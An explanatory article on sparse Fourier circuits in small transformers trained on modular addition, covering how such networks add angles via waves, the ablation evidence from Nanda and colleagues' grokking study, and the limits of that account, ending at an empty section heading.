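# Sparse Fourier circuits in trained neural networks and their use as ground truth for testing interpretability methods

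## Modular addition, small transformers and the Fourier basis

A sparse Fourier circuit is the part of a trained neural network that computes its answer from a few sine and cosine waves. The best-studied examples are in small transformers (the type of network that also underlies language models) trained to add two whole numbers and give the remainder after division by a prime. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) traced much of this computation in the weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Interpretability researchers, who try to work out how trained networks arrive at their outputs, seldom have a known answer to check a method against, but these circuits seem to provide one. How good it is depends on whether researchers know the procedure that a given network has learned, not just the rule it was trained to follow.

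### The task

Modular addition takes two whole numbers, adds them and keeps the remainder after division by a fixed number p, the modulus. When p = 113, adding 70 and 50 gives 7, because 120 is 7 more than 113. *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?* (Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a clock, where p = 12 and five hours after eight o'clock is one o'clock. The answers run from 0 to p − 1 and then start again, so it helps to picture the numbers on a circle, with 112 next to 0 when p = 113.

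For p = 113 there are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible input pairs, few enough to check a network on every one. Nanda and colleagues trained on 30 percent of the pairs, about 3,800, and tested on the rest. A network can get all its training pairs right either by storing each answer separately or by computing something that works for every pair, and only its performance on the unseen pairs distinguishes the two. Zhao (2026) points out in *From Approximation to Emergence* that the training and test pairs come from one finite table, so a failure on the test pairs cannot come from a change in the kind of question.

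The network receives each number as a separate symbol, with no information about its digits, its size or its relation to the other numbers. Any circle found inside a trained network is therefore a product of training. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), who trained small transformers on a range of such tables in *Grokking*, point out that to the network, multiplying nonzero numbers modulo a prime p is the same task as adding modulo p − 1. Every nonzero remainder modulo p is a power of one well-chosen number (modulo 7, the powers of 3 run through 3, 2, 6, 4, 5, 1), and multiplying powers means adding their exponents, so the two tables differ only in the names of their symbols.

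### From "a b =" to an answer

Nanda and colleagues gave their main network inputs of the form "a b =", for instance "70 50 =", and read its answer from the output at the equals sign. The network has a single layer, with an attention step and an MLP step.

The network first looks up the vectors for 70, 50 and "=" in the embedding, a table with one learned vector (a list of 128 numbers) for each symbol. It then adds to each a second learned vector that marks the symbol's position in the input.

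At this stage the vector at the "=" position contains no information about 70 or 50. The attention layer brings in that information from the other two positions. Each of the layer's four heads assigns the three positions weights that add up to 1, then adds the weighted sum of their transformed vectors to the vector at "=". The weights depend on the input, so a head can put more weight on the first number for some pairs and on the second for others. In the trained network, the "=" position receives only 0.1 to 0.4 percent of the weight on average, so each head divides nearly all of its attention between a and b.

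The MLP then works on the vector above "=", which we can call x. It has 512 neurons. Each neuron forms a weighted sum of the 128 entries of x, adds a constant, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise, an operation with the name ReLU. A last set of weights, the unembedding, turns the outcome into 113 logits, one score for each possible answer, and the highest logit is the prediction. In symbols, with h for the list of 512 neuron outputs:

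h = ReLU(W_in x + b_in)

logits = W_U (W_out h + x)

The W's are tables of learned weights, and b_in holds the constants. The lone x in the second line is a skip connection, which also carries the vector around the MLP unchanged.

The nonlinear steps are essential. If a network only added one contribution from a to another from b, its average score for the right answer over all 12,769 pairs would equal its average score for the answer one too high, so the right answer could not score highest every time. Attention is not always needed, since Pearce and colleagues solved addition modulo 67 with a 24-neuron MLP that had none.

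### Training and grokking

Training starts from random weights and changes them step by step to lower the loss. The network's logits are converted into probabilities, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the right answer. Equal probabilities for all 113 answers would give a loss of about 4.7. Nanda and colleagues also used weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step.

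Grokking is a jump in a network's accuracy on unseen examples long after the network has fitted its training examples. Power and colleagues reported and named it. They set up one run, on division modulo 97, to show how late the jump can come. Training accuracy was close to perfect in under 1,000 steps, but accuracy on unseen pairs barely moved for the first 100,000 steps and took nearly a million to catch up. In Nanda and colleagues' addition network, the jump came after around 10,000 passes through the training data.

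The delay depends on the training settings. On a simpler task with strings of ones and zeros, Pearce and colleagues found that the network kept its memorised answers when weight decay was too low, and that training and test loss fell together when it was much higher. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, induced grokking on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on algorithmic tasks. So we can't tell from a late jump alone which procedure a network has learned, and a network can learn to add without a late jump.

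### Circuits and ablation

*Zoom In*, a 2020 article by Chris Olah and collaborators, defined a circuit as a computational subgraph of a neural network, consisting of a set of features and the weights that connect them. A feature in this sense is a direction in the space of a layer's activations, the values that its neurons take on a given input. It may be one neuron or a weighted combination of many. Reverse-engineering a network means working back from the weights to a description of the procedure they carry out. *Visualizing Weights* (2021), from the same series of articles, compares this to recovering a computer program from its compiled form, with the weights corresponding to the machine instructions.

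Zhao's stricter definition requires the variables in the subgraph to be sufficient to reproduce a stated behaviour under a stated intervention on the network. A circuit claim under this definition always concerns one behaviour on one set of inputs. For modular addition that set can be the entire addition table, but for a language model it is a sample of possible texts, and the model may behave differently on a text outside the sample.

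Ablation, the basic intervention, means removing or replacing part of the computation and running the network again to see what changes. The replacement can be zero or the part's average value over many inputs. Nanda and colleagues tried both on the skip connection around the MLP. Accuracy did not change, and the loss stayed tiny, rising from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 9.1 × 10⁻⁷ with zero and to 7.3 × 10⁻⁷ with the average. Setting the attention heads to zero instead raised the loss to 24.3, far worse than guessing. Because ablating the skip connection had so little effect, they left it out of their analysis and treated the logits as W_U W_out h, so that each neuron adds a fixed pattern of 113 scores in proportion to its activity.

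Ablating part of a network by setting it to zero can put the network in a state that no ordinary input would produce, as Zhao warns about interventions of this type. Some of the damage may come from that unusual state rather than from the loss of the part.

### Waves over the remainders

Many quantities inside the network depend on a single number from 0 to 112. Each of the 128 columns of the embedding table is one: feed in a number, get out a value. The discrete Fourier transform rewrites any such function as a sum of waves. For a whole number k, the waves of frequency k are cos(2πkx/p) and sin(2πkx/p), which go through k full cycles as x runs once around the circle. When p is odd, every function f on the numbers 0 to p − 1 has exactly one expansion

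f(x) = m + Σ [A_k cos(2πkx/p) + B_k sin(2πkx/p)], with k running from 1 to (p − 1)/2.

Here m is the average of f. The coefficient A_k is 2/p times the sum of f(x) cos(2πkx/p) over all x, and B_k is the same with the sine. Each coefficient measures how closely f rises and falls with one wave. The two coefficients of a frequency together fix how strong that frequency is and where on the circle it peaks. Nothing gets lost, since p values go in and p coefficients come out. (The word "Fourier" also turns up in work on functions of bits, where the waves are parities, which record whether an even or odd number of chosen bits are on; the subject here is the waves over remainders.)

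The sum stops halfway because, at whole numbers, frequency p − k adds no new functions beyond those of frequency k. At a whole number x, the angle 2π(p − k)x/p equals x full turns minus 2πkx/p. Full turns don't affect the sine or cosine, so the cosine is the same and the sine changes sign. With p = 7, for example, frequency 6 gives the same cosine values as frequency 1. For p = 113, the frequencies 1 to 112 form 56 pairs, and the resulting 56 cosines and 56 sines, together with the constant, make up the 113 functions of the Fourier basis.

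How many of these a function needs varies a great deal. With p = 7 there are three frequencies, and their cosines take these values:

| x | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Frequency 3 | 1/7 + 2/7 × (sum of the three) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0 |
| 3 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0 |
| 4 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0 |
| 5 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0 |
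| 6 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0 |

The function in the second column needs only one frequency, so A_1 = 1 and all its other coefficients are zero. The last column is a spike, with the value 1 at the number 0 and 0 at the other six. It needs the constant and all three frequencies, with each frequency at strength 2/7. The three cosines add up to 3 at x = 0 and to −1/2 everywhere else, where the constant cancels their contribution. A spike at another number has the same strengths, but its waves are shifted along the circle.

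A function is sparse in the Fourier basis when a few frequencies account for nearly all of it. The cosine is sparse in this basis, and the spike is as far from sparse as a function can be. Sparsity depends on the basis, however, and in the plain list of values the spike is the sparser of the two, with one nonzero entry where the cosine has seven. Finding sparsity in the Fourier basis is informative about a trained network because an arbitrary list of 113 values would spread over all 56 frequencies. Coefficients in a real network are never exactly zero, so someone has to decide which are small enough to ignore.

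Neuron activations and logits depend on both a and b, so their Fourier basis consists of products of a wave in a and a wave in b. For p = 113, there are 12,769 such products, counting the constant as a wave.

The fraction of variance explained measures how much of a quantity an approximation captures. It is 1 minus the ratio of the approximation's summed squared errors to the summed squared deviations of the quantity from its own average. A perfect fit scores 1, and a fit no better than the average scores 0. If we keep only the constant and frequency 1, the cosine in the table scores 1 and the spike scores one third. A spike on 113 numbers spreads evenly over 56 frequencies, so any five of them would explain only about 9 percent of its variance. A high score means that the approximation has the right shape, but ablation is needed to test whether the network depends on that shape.

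A network can do modular addition with only a few frequencies because its prediction depends only on which logit is highest. A sum of a few waves can peak at the right answer without being flat everywhere else. An output of 1 for the right answer and 0 for the other 112 requires every frequency at equal strength, and Zhao writes the whole addition table in this form.

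## How a sparse Fourier circuit adds two numbers

Waves suit modular addition because angles wrap around as remainders do. Nanda and colleagues claim that their transformers use this property in a procedure they call Fourier multiplication, which turns each number into an angle, adds the two angles, and scores every possible answer by how closely its angle matches the total. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) still gives this formula as the known computation for the task.

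At frequency k, the number x has the angle w_k x, where w_k = 2πk/p. With p = 113 and k = 14, adding 1 to x turns the angle by 14/113 of a full turn. The number 70 is therefore at 980/113 turns, or 76/113 of a turn after removing full turns, and 50 is at 22/113. These angles add up to 98/113 of a turn, which is also the angle of 7, the remainder when 70 + 50 is divided by 113. The circuit doesn't need a separate step to subtract 113, because subtracting 113 from a number changes its angle by a whole number of turns.

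The procedure represents an angle by its cosine and sine because together they determine the position on the circle, and both vary continuously as the angle goes around. An angle stored as a single number would jump from 2π back to 0 once per turn, and the network would need a way to handle that jump.

### Looking up the waves

For each frequency in use, the embedding first produces four values: the cosine and sine of the angle for a, and the cosine and sine of the angle for b. It does this without computing any trigonometry. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking* (Nanda and Lieberum, 2022) points out that a lookup table with one row per number can hold any function of that number, so training only has to put the right 113 values into the table. These values can lie along any direction in the 128-dimensional embedding space, not just in a single column. The cosine and sine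 directions of one frequency span a frequency plane, in which the 113 numbers lie on a circle. Five frequencies take up ten of the 128 dimensions.

### Adding the angles

The next step turns these four values into the cosine and sine of the total angle, w_k(a + b). With θ_a for the angle w_k a and θ_b for the angle w_k b, the angle-addition identities are:

cos(θ_a + θ_b) = cos θ_a cos θ_b − sin θ_a sin θ_b

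sin(θ_a + θ_b) = sin θ_a cos θ_b + cos θ_a sin θ_b

For 70 and 50 at frequency 14, the cosines of their angles are −0.468 and 0.341, and the sines are −0.884 and 0.940. The angle-addition identities combine these into 0.672 and −0.741, the cosine and sine of the angle for 7.

This is the hard step for a network because each term on the right multiplies a function of a by a function of b, while most of a transformer's operations only form weighted sums. Nanda and colleagues attribute the multiplication to the attention layer and the MLP together.

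Attention can multiply because its weights depend on the input and so do the vectors it averages. Suppose a head puts the weight 1/2 + α(cos θ_a − cos θ_b) on the first number and the rest on the second, and suppose it copies over the sine of each. Its output is then

1/2 (sin θ_a + sin θ_b) + α (cos θ_a − cos θ_b)(sin θ_a − sin θ_b).

Multiplying out the last two brackets gives mixed terms that add up to −α sin(w_k(a + b)), plus terms that depend on a alone or on b alone. Later weights can undo the minus sign. Nanda and colleagues found attention weights of nearly this form, usually with a sine part as well, in all four heads of their main network. They concluded that two of the heads form products in this way and that the other two mainly strengthen the waves from the embedding.

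The MLP has no multiplication step, but applying a nonlinear function to a sum can produce products of the inputs. Squaring is the simplest case, since (u + v)² contains the product 2uv. ReLU also mixes its inputs, but with more unwanted terms. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that enough ReLU neurons can still get the sum right. Each neuron applies ReLU to cos(w_k a + φ₁) + cos(w_k b + φ₂), where φ₁ and φ₂ are random phase shifts, and passes the result to answer c with weight cos(w_k c + φ₁ + φ₂). A single neuron's contribution is mostly unwanted terms, but these cancel when averaged over many neurons with different phases, leaving a positive multiple of cos(w_k(a + b − c)). The probability of a correct prediction tends to 1 as the layer gets wider, for any choice of nonzero frequencies.

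That proof gives a and b independent phases. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, studied two-layer networks that pass a and b through the same weights, so both waves have the same phase φ, and found that training sets the output phase to 2φ. The cancellation is then incomplete. With squaring in place of ReLU, the average over φ works out to

1/2 cos(w_k(a + b − c)) + 1/4 cos(w_k(2a − c)) + 1/4 cos(w_k(2b − c)),

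so the answers 2a and 2b also get a boost, half as strong as the right answer's. He and colleagues prove that the whole network approximates what they call a flawed indicator function, which still has its highest value at the correct sum.

The formula for the output does not specify which parts of the computation happen in the attention layer and which in the MLP. Several arrangements of the weights can produce the same cosine, and some trained networks combine the two inputs quite differently at the same frequencies. Nanda and Lieberum call the details of the multiplication highly convoluted even in the original transformer.

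### Scoring the answers

Once cos(w_k(a + b)) and sin(w_k(a + b)) are available, a third identity scores each possible answer c:

cos(w_k(a + b − c)) = cos(w_k(a + b)) cos(w_k c) + sin(w_k(a + b)) sin(w_k c).

This looks like another multiplication, but c is not an input. Each of the 113 answers has its own logit, so cos(w_k c) and sin(w_k c) are constants that the network can store as weights. The step is linear, and Nanda and colleagues place it in the product W_U W_out, the combined weights from the neurons to the logits. The same weights add up the scores for all the frequencies in use:

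logit for c ≈ Σ α_k cos(w_k(a + b − c)), where k runs over the key frequencies.

The key frequencies are the few that a given trained network uses to compute its answer, and α_k is the strength of frequency k. Every cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the remainder when a + b is divided by p, because the angle is then a whole number of turns. When p is prime, no other value of c makes a cosine reach 1 at any nonzero frequency.

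### Why one frequency is not enough

A single frequency gives the right answer the highest score, but only by a small margin. For p = 113, the right answer scores 1 and the closest wrong answers score cos(2π/113), a difference of about 0.0015. At frequency 1, these wrong answers are the two neighbours of the right answer. At frequency 14, they are the answers that are off by 8, because 14 × 8 = 112, one short of a full turn. For 70 + 50, which is 7 mod 113, the answer 15 scores 0.998 at frequency 14, while the answer 8 scores only 0.712.

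An error of 0.002 in one score could therefore change the prediction. A small lead also keeps the loss high, because the network's probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of its logits and so depend only on the differences between them. The network can widen these differences by multiplying all its scores by a constant. To match the loss of 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ in Nanda and colleagues' main network, it would have to multiply a single cosine by about 10,000 (calculated from the formula, like the other scores and leads below). Large logits require large weights, which weight decay penalizes. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) note in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that single-frequency networks are possible, but that training rarely produces them.

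Adding frequencies helps because their closest rivals lie in different places. All the cosines peak together at the right answer, and elsewhere they mostly disagree. The main network's key frequencies are 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With equal weights, the right answer scores 5, and some of its rivals score as follows:

| Frequency | Off by 1 | Off by 8 | Off by 16 | Off by 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.712 | 0.998 | 0.994 | −0.152 |
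| 35 | −0.367 | −0.990 | 0.962 | 0.392 |
| 41 | −0.651 | 0.819 | 0.341 | 0.994 |
| 42 | −0.692 | 0.986 | 0.945 | 0.443 |
| 52 | −0.969 | −0.418 | −0.651 | 0.712 |
| Sum | −1.97 | 1.40 | 2.59 | 2.39 |
| Lead of the right answer | 6.97 | 3.60 | 2.41 | 2.61 |

Frequency 14 barely separates the right answer from one that is off by 8, but frequency 35 is almost at its minimum there. At 16, frequencies 14, 35 and 42 are all close to 1, and the sum stays down mainly because of frequency 52. (Nanda and colleagues, who use the same example, print −0.56 for frequency 52 at 16; the cosine is −0.65.) Over all 112 wrong answers the smallest lead is the one at 16, on either side of the right answer:

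5 − (0.994 + 0.962 + 0.341 + 0.945 − 0.651) ≈ 2.41.

For 70 + 50, these closest rivals are 23 and 104. The lead over them is 48 percent of the peak, compared with 0.15 percent for a single frequency, so a multiplier of about 7 is enough to reach the same loss. A trained network doesn't weight its frequencies exactly equally, so its leads will differ somewhat.

### How many frequencies a large modulus needs

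With a single frequency, the correct answer's lead over the runner-up shrinks roughly as 2π²/p², so for p near a million it would be about 2 × 10⁻¹¹. Using more frequencies widens the lead, and the number needed grows far more slowly than p.

A counting argument shows why the number of frequencies must grow with p. For p = 113 and any two frequencies, dividing each frequency's circle into ten equal arcs gives 100 combinations of arcs. There are 113 numbers, so two of them must share a combination. Their difference d turns both angles by less than a tenth of a turn, so the answer that is off by d scores more than 2 cos(36°), or about 1.62, while the correct answer scores 2. No pair of frequencies can therefore give the correct answer a lead of more than about 0.38. With m frequencies there are 10^m combinations, so the same argument applies only when p is greater than 10^m. This suggests that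 the number of frequencies needed grows with the number of digits in p.

McCracken and colleagues show that a number of this order is also enough, even with frequencies picked at random. They model each logit as an equal-weight sum of m cosines. Suppose that the right answer should lead every other answer by more than a share δ of the peak, with probability at least ρ. Their theorem asks for

m > [2 ln p − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)] / [ln(π/δ) − 1].

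For a lead of a tenth of the peak and even odds (δ = 0.1, ρ = 0.5), this comes to four frequencies for p = 113 and twelve for p near a million. A wrong answer scores close to the peak only if nearly all its cosines are close to 1. Each added frequency cuts the chance of that by a roughly constant factor, while the number of wrong answers grows only in proportion to p. The theorem covers randomly chosen frequencies, so a lucky choice can do much better, as the five frequencies above do.

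More frequencies could widen the right answer's lead. With all 56 at equal weight, the right answer scores 56 and every wrong answer scores −1/2. *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* (2025) uses the full sum, with frequencies counted from 0 to p − 1, in a proof about ReLU networks. The right answer then scores p and all others score 0. If the network approximates the waves at each frequency to within τ, the lead is still at least (1 − 4τ)p. But each frequency needs its own directions in the embedding and its own share of the neurons.

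### Why the choice of frequencies is not unique

Nothing in the task favours 14 or 35. Pick a whole number g from 1 to p − 1 and replace every number x by gx modulo p. Because p is prime, this only reorders the nonzero numbers, and it preserves addition, since ga + gb = g(a + b). It changes the waves in a simple way:

cos(2πk(gx)/p) = cos(2π(gk)x/p).

A wave of frequency k turns into a wave of frequency gk, taken modulo p and, if that is above p/2, subtracted from p.

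Suppose we rearrange the rows of a trained network's embedding and unembedding tables so that the number x gets the row that belonged to gx. The new network adds just as accurately, with the same leads and total weight size, but at different frequencies. With g = 8, the set 14, 35, 41, 42, 52 becomes 1, 54, 11, 3, 36. The smallest lead is still 2.41, but it now occurs at answers that are off by 2 instead of 16, because 8 × 2 = 16. For p = 113, this set belongs to a family of 56 equally good sets.

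The symmetry makes all single frequencies equivalent, but not all sets of five. The frequencies 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 give a smallest lead of only about 0.085, because all five cosines are still close to 1 at the neighbouring answers. The roughly 3.8 million ways to choose five frequencies out of 56 fall into more than 68,000 families of equivalent sets.

If the random starting weights and the random choice of training pairs treat all the symbols alike, every set within a family is equally likely to come out of training, and which one does depends on the run. For their two-layer networks, He and colleagues prove that the frequencies compete within each neuron, and that a large initial strength and a well-aligned initial phase decide which one takes over. In similar networks, *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) reports that the surviving frequencies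 spread almost evenly over all the possible ones, as the symmetry would suggest. Nanda and Lieberum saw both the frequencies and their number change with the random seed. The weights of solutions at different frequencies also differ by more than the order of the neurons, as Nanda remarks in the comments on their article.

McCracken and colleagues use the symmetry to compare neurons by relabelling the numbers so that each neuron's frequency becomes 1. This does not always work when the modulus is not prime. Modulo 66, for example, a wave of frequency 11 takes only six positions on the circle, so no relabelling can turn it into a wave of frequency 1, which takes 66.

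Researchers therefore need to find the key frequencies separately in each trained network, as well as know the task and the formula, before they can write down a reference circuit. A reference circuit is the description of a network's circuit against which a method's output is graded.

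## The evidence that a trained transformer uses this circuit

Nanda and colleagues trained their main network for 40,000 epochs (passes through the training data), using all the training pairs at every step and a weight decay parameter of 1. They then read the network's five key frequencies from its weights. They give four pieces of evidence that the network carries out Fourier multiplication. The first three describe patterns in the weights and activations, and the last uses ablation to test whether the network depends on those patterns.

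### Waves throughout the network

Nanda and colleagues took the Fourier transform of every column of the embedding table and measured how strong each of the 56 frequencies was across the columns. Six frequencies stood out and the rest were negligible. Five of the six (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) are the key frequencies, which also matter in the later parts of the network.

Chance is a poor explanation for such a sparse pattern, and so is memorisation, because storing answers one by one does not require waves. The sixth frequency is strong in the embedding but contributes little to the answer, so a method that identified the circuit from the embedding alone would wrongly include it.

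The attention weights and logits are also made up of waves. In each attention head, waves of a single frequency explain 98 to 99 percent of the variance in the weight on the first number. That frequency is 35 in one head, 52 in another and 42 in the other two. Of the 12,769 products in the two-input Fourier basis, only 20 contribute significantly to the logits. Each multiplies a wave in a by a wave in b of the same frequency, and there are four such products for each of the five key frequencies.

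Periodic patterns do not show what the network computes, however. Subtracting sin θ_a sin θ_b from cos θ_a cos θ_b gives cos(θ_a + θ_b), but adding them gives cos(θ_a − θ_b), which does not help find the sum. We need the coefficients of the two products to tell which one the network computes.

### From the neurons to the logits

The combined weights W_U W_out form a table with 113 rows, one per answer, and 512 columns, one per neuron. Its rank is the number of independent weighted sums of the neurons that can affect the logits. The rank could be as high as 113, but Nanda and colleagues found that it is about 10. When they removed the parts of the table that vary across the answers as the cosine or sine of a key frequency, the remainder had a norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) below 0.55 percent of the whole table's. Almost everything the neurons contribute to the answer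 therefore passes through ten weighted sums, so a second mechanism that scores the answers at other frequencies could contribute very little.

Fourier multiplication predicts the form of each of the ten sums. The one that feeds the cosine at frequency 14, for example, should be a multiple of cos(w_14(a + b)). Its two largest terms are 44.6 cos(w_14 a) cos(w_14 b) and −43.6 sin(w_14 a) sin(w_14 b). If the coefficients had exactly the same size, the terms would add up to an exact multiple of cos(w_14(a + b)). They actually add up to 44.1 cos(w_14(a + b)) + 0.5 cos(w_14(a − b)), so the unwanted second wave has about 1 percent of the amplitude of the first. In each of the ten sums, a single term of the predicted form explains between 93.2 and 98.2 percent of the variance.

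Some of this agreement follows from the network's accuracy. If only these ten sums feed the logits, and the highest logit is nearly always right, then the cosine and sine sums at the key frequencies must usually point towards the angle of a + b. But their size could vary a lot between input pairs, and measuring accuracy alone would not show this.

Nanda and colleagues also fitted the whole formula, Σ α_k cos(w_k(a + b − c)), to all 113 × 113 × 113 (about 1.4 million) logits. With only five adjustable strengths, the formula explains 95 percent of the variance.

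### Single neurons

If the network adds angles through products of waves, these products should appear in the neurons' activations. Nanda and colleagues fitted each neuron's activations with a degree-2 polynomial, which is a weighted sum of waves in a and b that share one frequency, and products of two such waves. For 433 of the 512 neurons (85 percent), the best polynomial explained more than 85 percent of the variance.

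They then sorted the 433 neurons by frequency. Within each group, the weights from the neurons to the logits vary across the answers almost entirely as a cosine and a sine at the group's frequency. For instance, the group for frequency 14 has 44 neurons, and their weights to the logits have negligible components at all other frequencies.

This is strong evidence against the possibility that every neuron carries a little of every frequency and the waves are visible only in sums over the whole layer. Most of the MLP divides into five groups that work in parallel, and their outputs combine in the logits. The individual neuron is therefore a sensible unit for describing this network, which researchers can't assume for other networks.

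### Removing and replacing parts

All of this could also be true of a network that contains waves but gets its answers in some other way. To test this, Nanda and colleagues wrote the logits for all 12,769 pairs in the Fourier basis, set selected components to zero and recomputed the loss. Removing any one of the five key frequencies raised the loss significantly, while removing any of the other 51 did not raise it. Keeping only the 40 components that belong to the key frequencies lowered the loss by 70 percent.

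We need to test both removing all the other frequencies and removing the key ones, because a network without a sparse circuit can pass the first test on accuracy. Suppose a network has memorised the entire addition table, with a logit of L for the right answer and 0 for every other. Its logits are spikes, which spread evenly over all 56 frequencies. If we keep only the five key frequencies, the right answer still wins for every pair, with a lead of at least 4 percent of L. If we remove those five instead, the right answer keeps at least 82 percent of its lead, so the network would perform almost as well as before. (Both figures follow from the cosines in the previous section.) By contrast, in four more training runs with other random seeds, removing the key frequencies raised the loss to between 6.5 and 11, far above the 4.7 that comes from giving every answer equal probability.

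These filters act on the logits, the network's final output. Nanda and colleagues also intervened one step earlier, on the neurons. Keeping only the ten directions that feed the key frequencies halved the loss. Removing only those ten raised it to 5.27, again worse than guessing. The rest of the neurons' activity therefore doesn't contain a weaker copy of the answer, and the logits it produces vary in ways that have little to do with the right answer.

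Their other replacements changed the loss only slightly in absolute terms:

| Change to the main network | Loss | Equivalent change in every lead |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.41 × 10⁻⁷ | 0 |
| Skip connection around the MLP set to zero | 9.12 × 10⁻⁷ | −1.33 |
| 433 neurons replaced by their polynomials | 2.48 × 10⁻⁷ | −0.03 |
| Attention weights replaced by a linear approximation | 2.12 × 10⁻⁷ | +0.13 |
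| Neuron activity restricted to the ten directions | 1.19 × 10⁻⁷ | +0.71 |
| Logits restricted to the key frequencies | 7.24 × 10⁻⁸ | +1.20 |
| Neurons restricted to waves in a + b | 5.54 × 10⁻⁸ | +1.47 |
| Logits replaced by five fitted cosines | 4.7 × 10⁻⁸ | +1.63 |

The last column converts the changes in loss to changes in logits. When the loss is this small, raising the right answer's logit by 1 relative to every wrong answer's divides the loss by about 2.7. The original loss would correspond to a lead of about 15 if there were only one wrong answer, so even the largest change in the table is only roughly a tenth of the lead.

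### What happens during training

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the final circuit, they could look for it in earlier checkpoints of the same network. They turned two of the ablations into progress measures, which track how far the circuit has developed while the network's accuracy on unseen pairs still looks flat.

Restricted loss is the loss when the logits keep only their constant term and the 20 products that make up the waves in a + b at the key frequencies. It falls when this part of the output becomes good enough to solve the task on its own. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs after removing only the key frequencies from the logits. Removing them should barely affect a memorised solution, which should be spread over many frequencies. A rising excluded loss therefore means that the network increasingly relies on the circuit, even for pairs it had already memorised.

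The two measures, together with the ordinary losses and the total size of the weights, divide the main run into three phases:

| Phase | Epochs | Training loss | Test loss | Excluded loss | Restricted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | falls | high | falls | high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | flat | flat | rises | starts to fall |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | low | drops suddenly | levels off | keeps falling |

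During circuit formation, the network's method changes while its training loss stays the same. The sum of the squared weights falls smoothly over these 8,000 epochs, then drops sharply in the cleanup phase. Nanda and colleagues argue that accuracy jumps late because the remains of the memorised solution still contribute to the logits of unseen pairs, without helping, and mask the circuit's output until weight decay has removed enough of them. In support of this, accuracy with only the key frequencies kept improves before ordinary accuracy does.

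The last two phases overlap. Restricted loss is still falling during the cleanup phase, and its curve bends just as the test loss begins to drop, so the circuit is still improving while the memorised part disappears. The waves also don't always form at the same time. In 575-lab's *Grokking on modular addition*, a re-run of this setup, one frequency had formed a clean circle by epoch 4,100 and another only after epoch 10,000.

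These results are evidence against the idea that grokking happens when a long random search finds a solution by chance, since the circuit grows steadily for thousands of epochs before the jump. But the measures depend on the key frequencies, which Nanda and colleagues took from the finished network and which someone watching a run in progress would not know. They suggest excluding each of the 56 frequencies in turn and taking the largest loss, which avoids this problem but still applies only to this kind of task. They also say they cannot predict when the jump will come.

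Their evidence that weight decay drives the process is that networks trained without it never grokked. The excluded loss did not rise in these runs either, so there was no sign of a circuit. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, worked in place of weight decay, but a penalty on the absolute size of the weights did not. Later theory gives weight decay a similar role. *The Geometry of Grokking* (2025) proves that, after memorisation, training approximately minimises the size of the weights while keeping the training loss at zero. He et al. find that memorisation is followed by two stages of generalisation, in which weight decay prunes noise and refines the waves.

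Researchers still disagree about why the jump comes so late. *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (2026) credits Nanda and colleagues with showing that the circuit forms while the training loss is flat, but lists several explanations of grokking, including competition between circuits and a change in how the network learns features. The measurements support the order of events in these runs whichever explanation is right.

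### How complete the account is

Nanda and colleagues write that they fully reverse-engineered the algorithm, and *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) still describes modular addition in the same terms. Nanda was more cautious in a later review of his article with Lieberum, acknowledging that the model has "some details we didn't fully understand". The measurements support his caution in three places.

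For 79 neurons, 15 percent of the layer, the polynomials explain less than 85 percent of the variance. Nanda and colleagues left these neurons as they were when they replaced the other 433 with polynomials, so the tiny change in loss isn't evidence about them. They can't be a separate route to the answer, because their output has to pass through the same ten directions as the other neurons' output. But they may help to build the waves in a + b, and the polynomials don't describe how. The 85 percent threshold is also a choice, and a neuron just above it counts as well described even though almost 15 percent of its variance is unexplained.

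The five cosines explain 95 percent of the variance in the main network's logits, which is a lot for a formula with only five adjustable numbers. But in a network that Nanda and colleagues trained on 80 percent of the pairs, the formula explains only 64 percent of the variance, although that network's loss is almost as low as the main network's.

We can reject the plain cosine formula when it explains little of the variance, but a high score is consistent with more than one algorithm. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) fitted the formula to a network whose MLP combines the two inputs by a different procedure. It explained 98 percent of the variance, more than in the network for which Nanda and colleagues proposed it. *Grokking Can Be Steered* reports that the trigonometric terms still explain 81 percent of the variance in artificial logits built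 purely from that other procedure.

The largest gap in the evidence concerns the MLP. For the attention heads, by contrast, Nanda and colleagues come close to deriving the waves from the weights. The vector at the "=" position is the same for every input, so the raw score that a head gives to a number depends only on that number and its position. The number's contribution comes from a lookup table of 113 values, which anyone can calculate from the weights without running the network on any pair. In each head, a single wave explains between 92 and 99 percent of the variance in this table. Because "=" receives almost no attention, the head's weight on a is an S-shaped function of the difference between the scores of a and b. Over the range the head uses, a straight line explains 97.5 percent of the variance of that function. The attention on a is therefore a nearly linear function of a wave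 in a minus the same wave in b, which is the pattern the circuit requires.

Nanda and colleagues fitted the polynomials to data rather than deriving them step by step. They ran the network on the possible inputs, recorded each neuron's activations and fitted the coefficients to them. The fit shows that the MLP outputs products of waves, but not how ReLU produces them from the input waves. ReLU bends sharply at zero, so a smooth polynomial can only approximate a neuron that switches on and off.

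Yip and colleagues therefore call the MLP in this work a black box. The analysis describes its inputs and outputs, but not how it turns one into the other. They point out that a layer can be checked by running it on every input, without understanding how it works. This is quick for 12,769 pairs, but the number of cases grows with the square of p, and much faster if the network adds more than two numbers. They later worked out the missing step for networks with constant attention, which were simpler than the original transformer.

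### When a replacement beats the original

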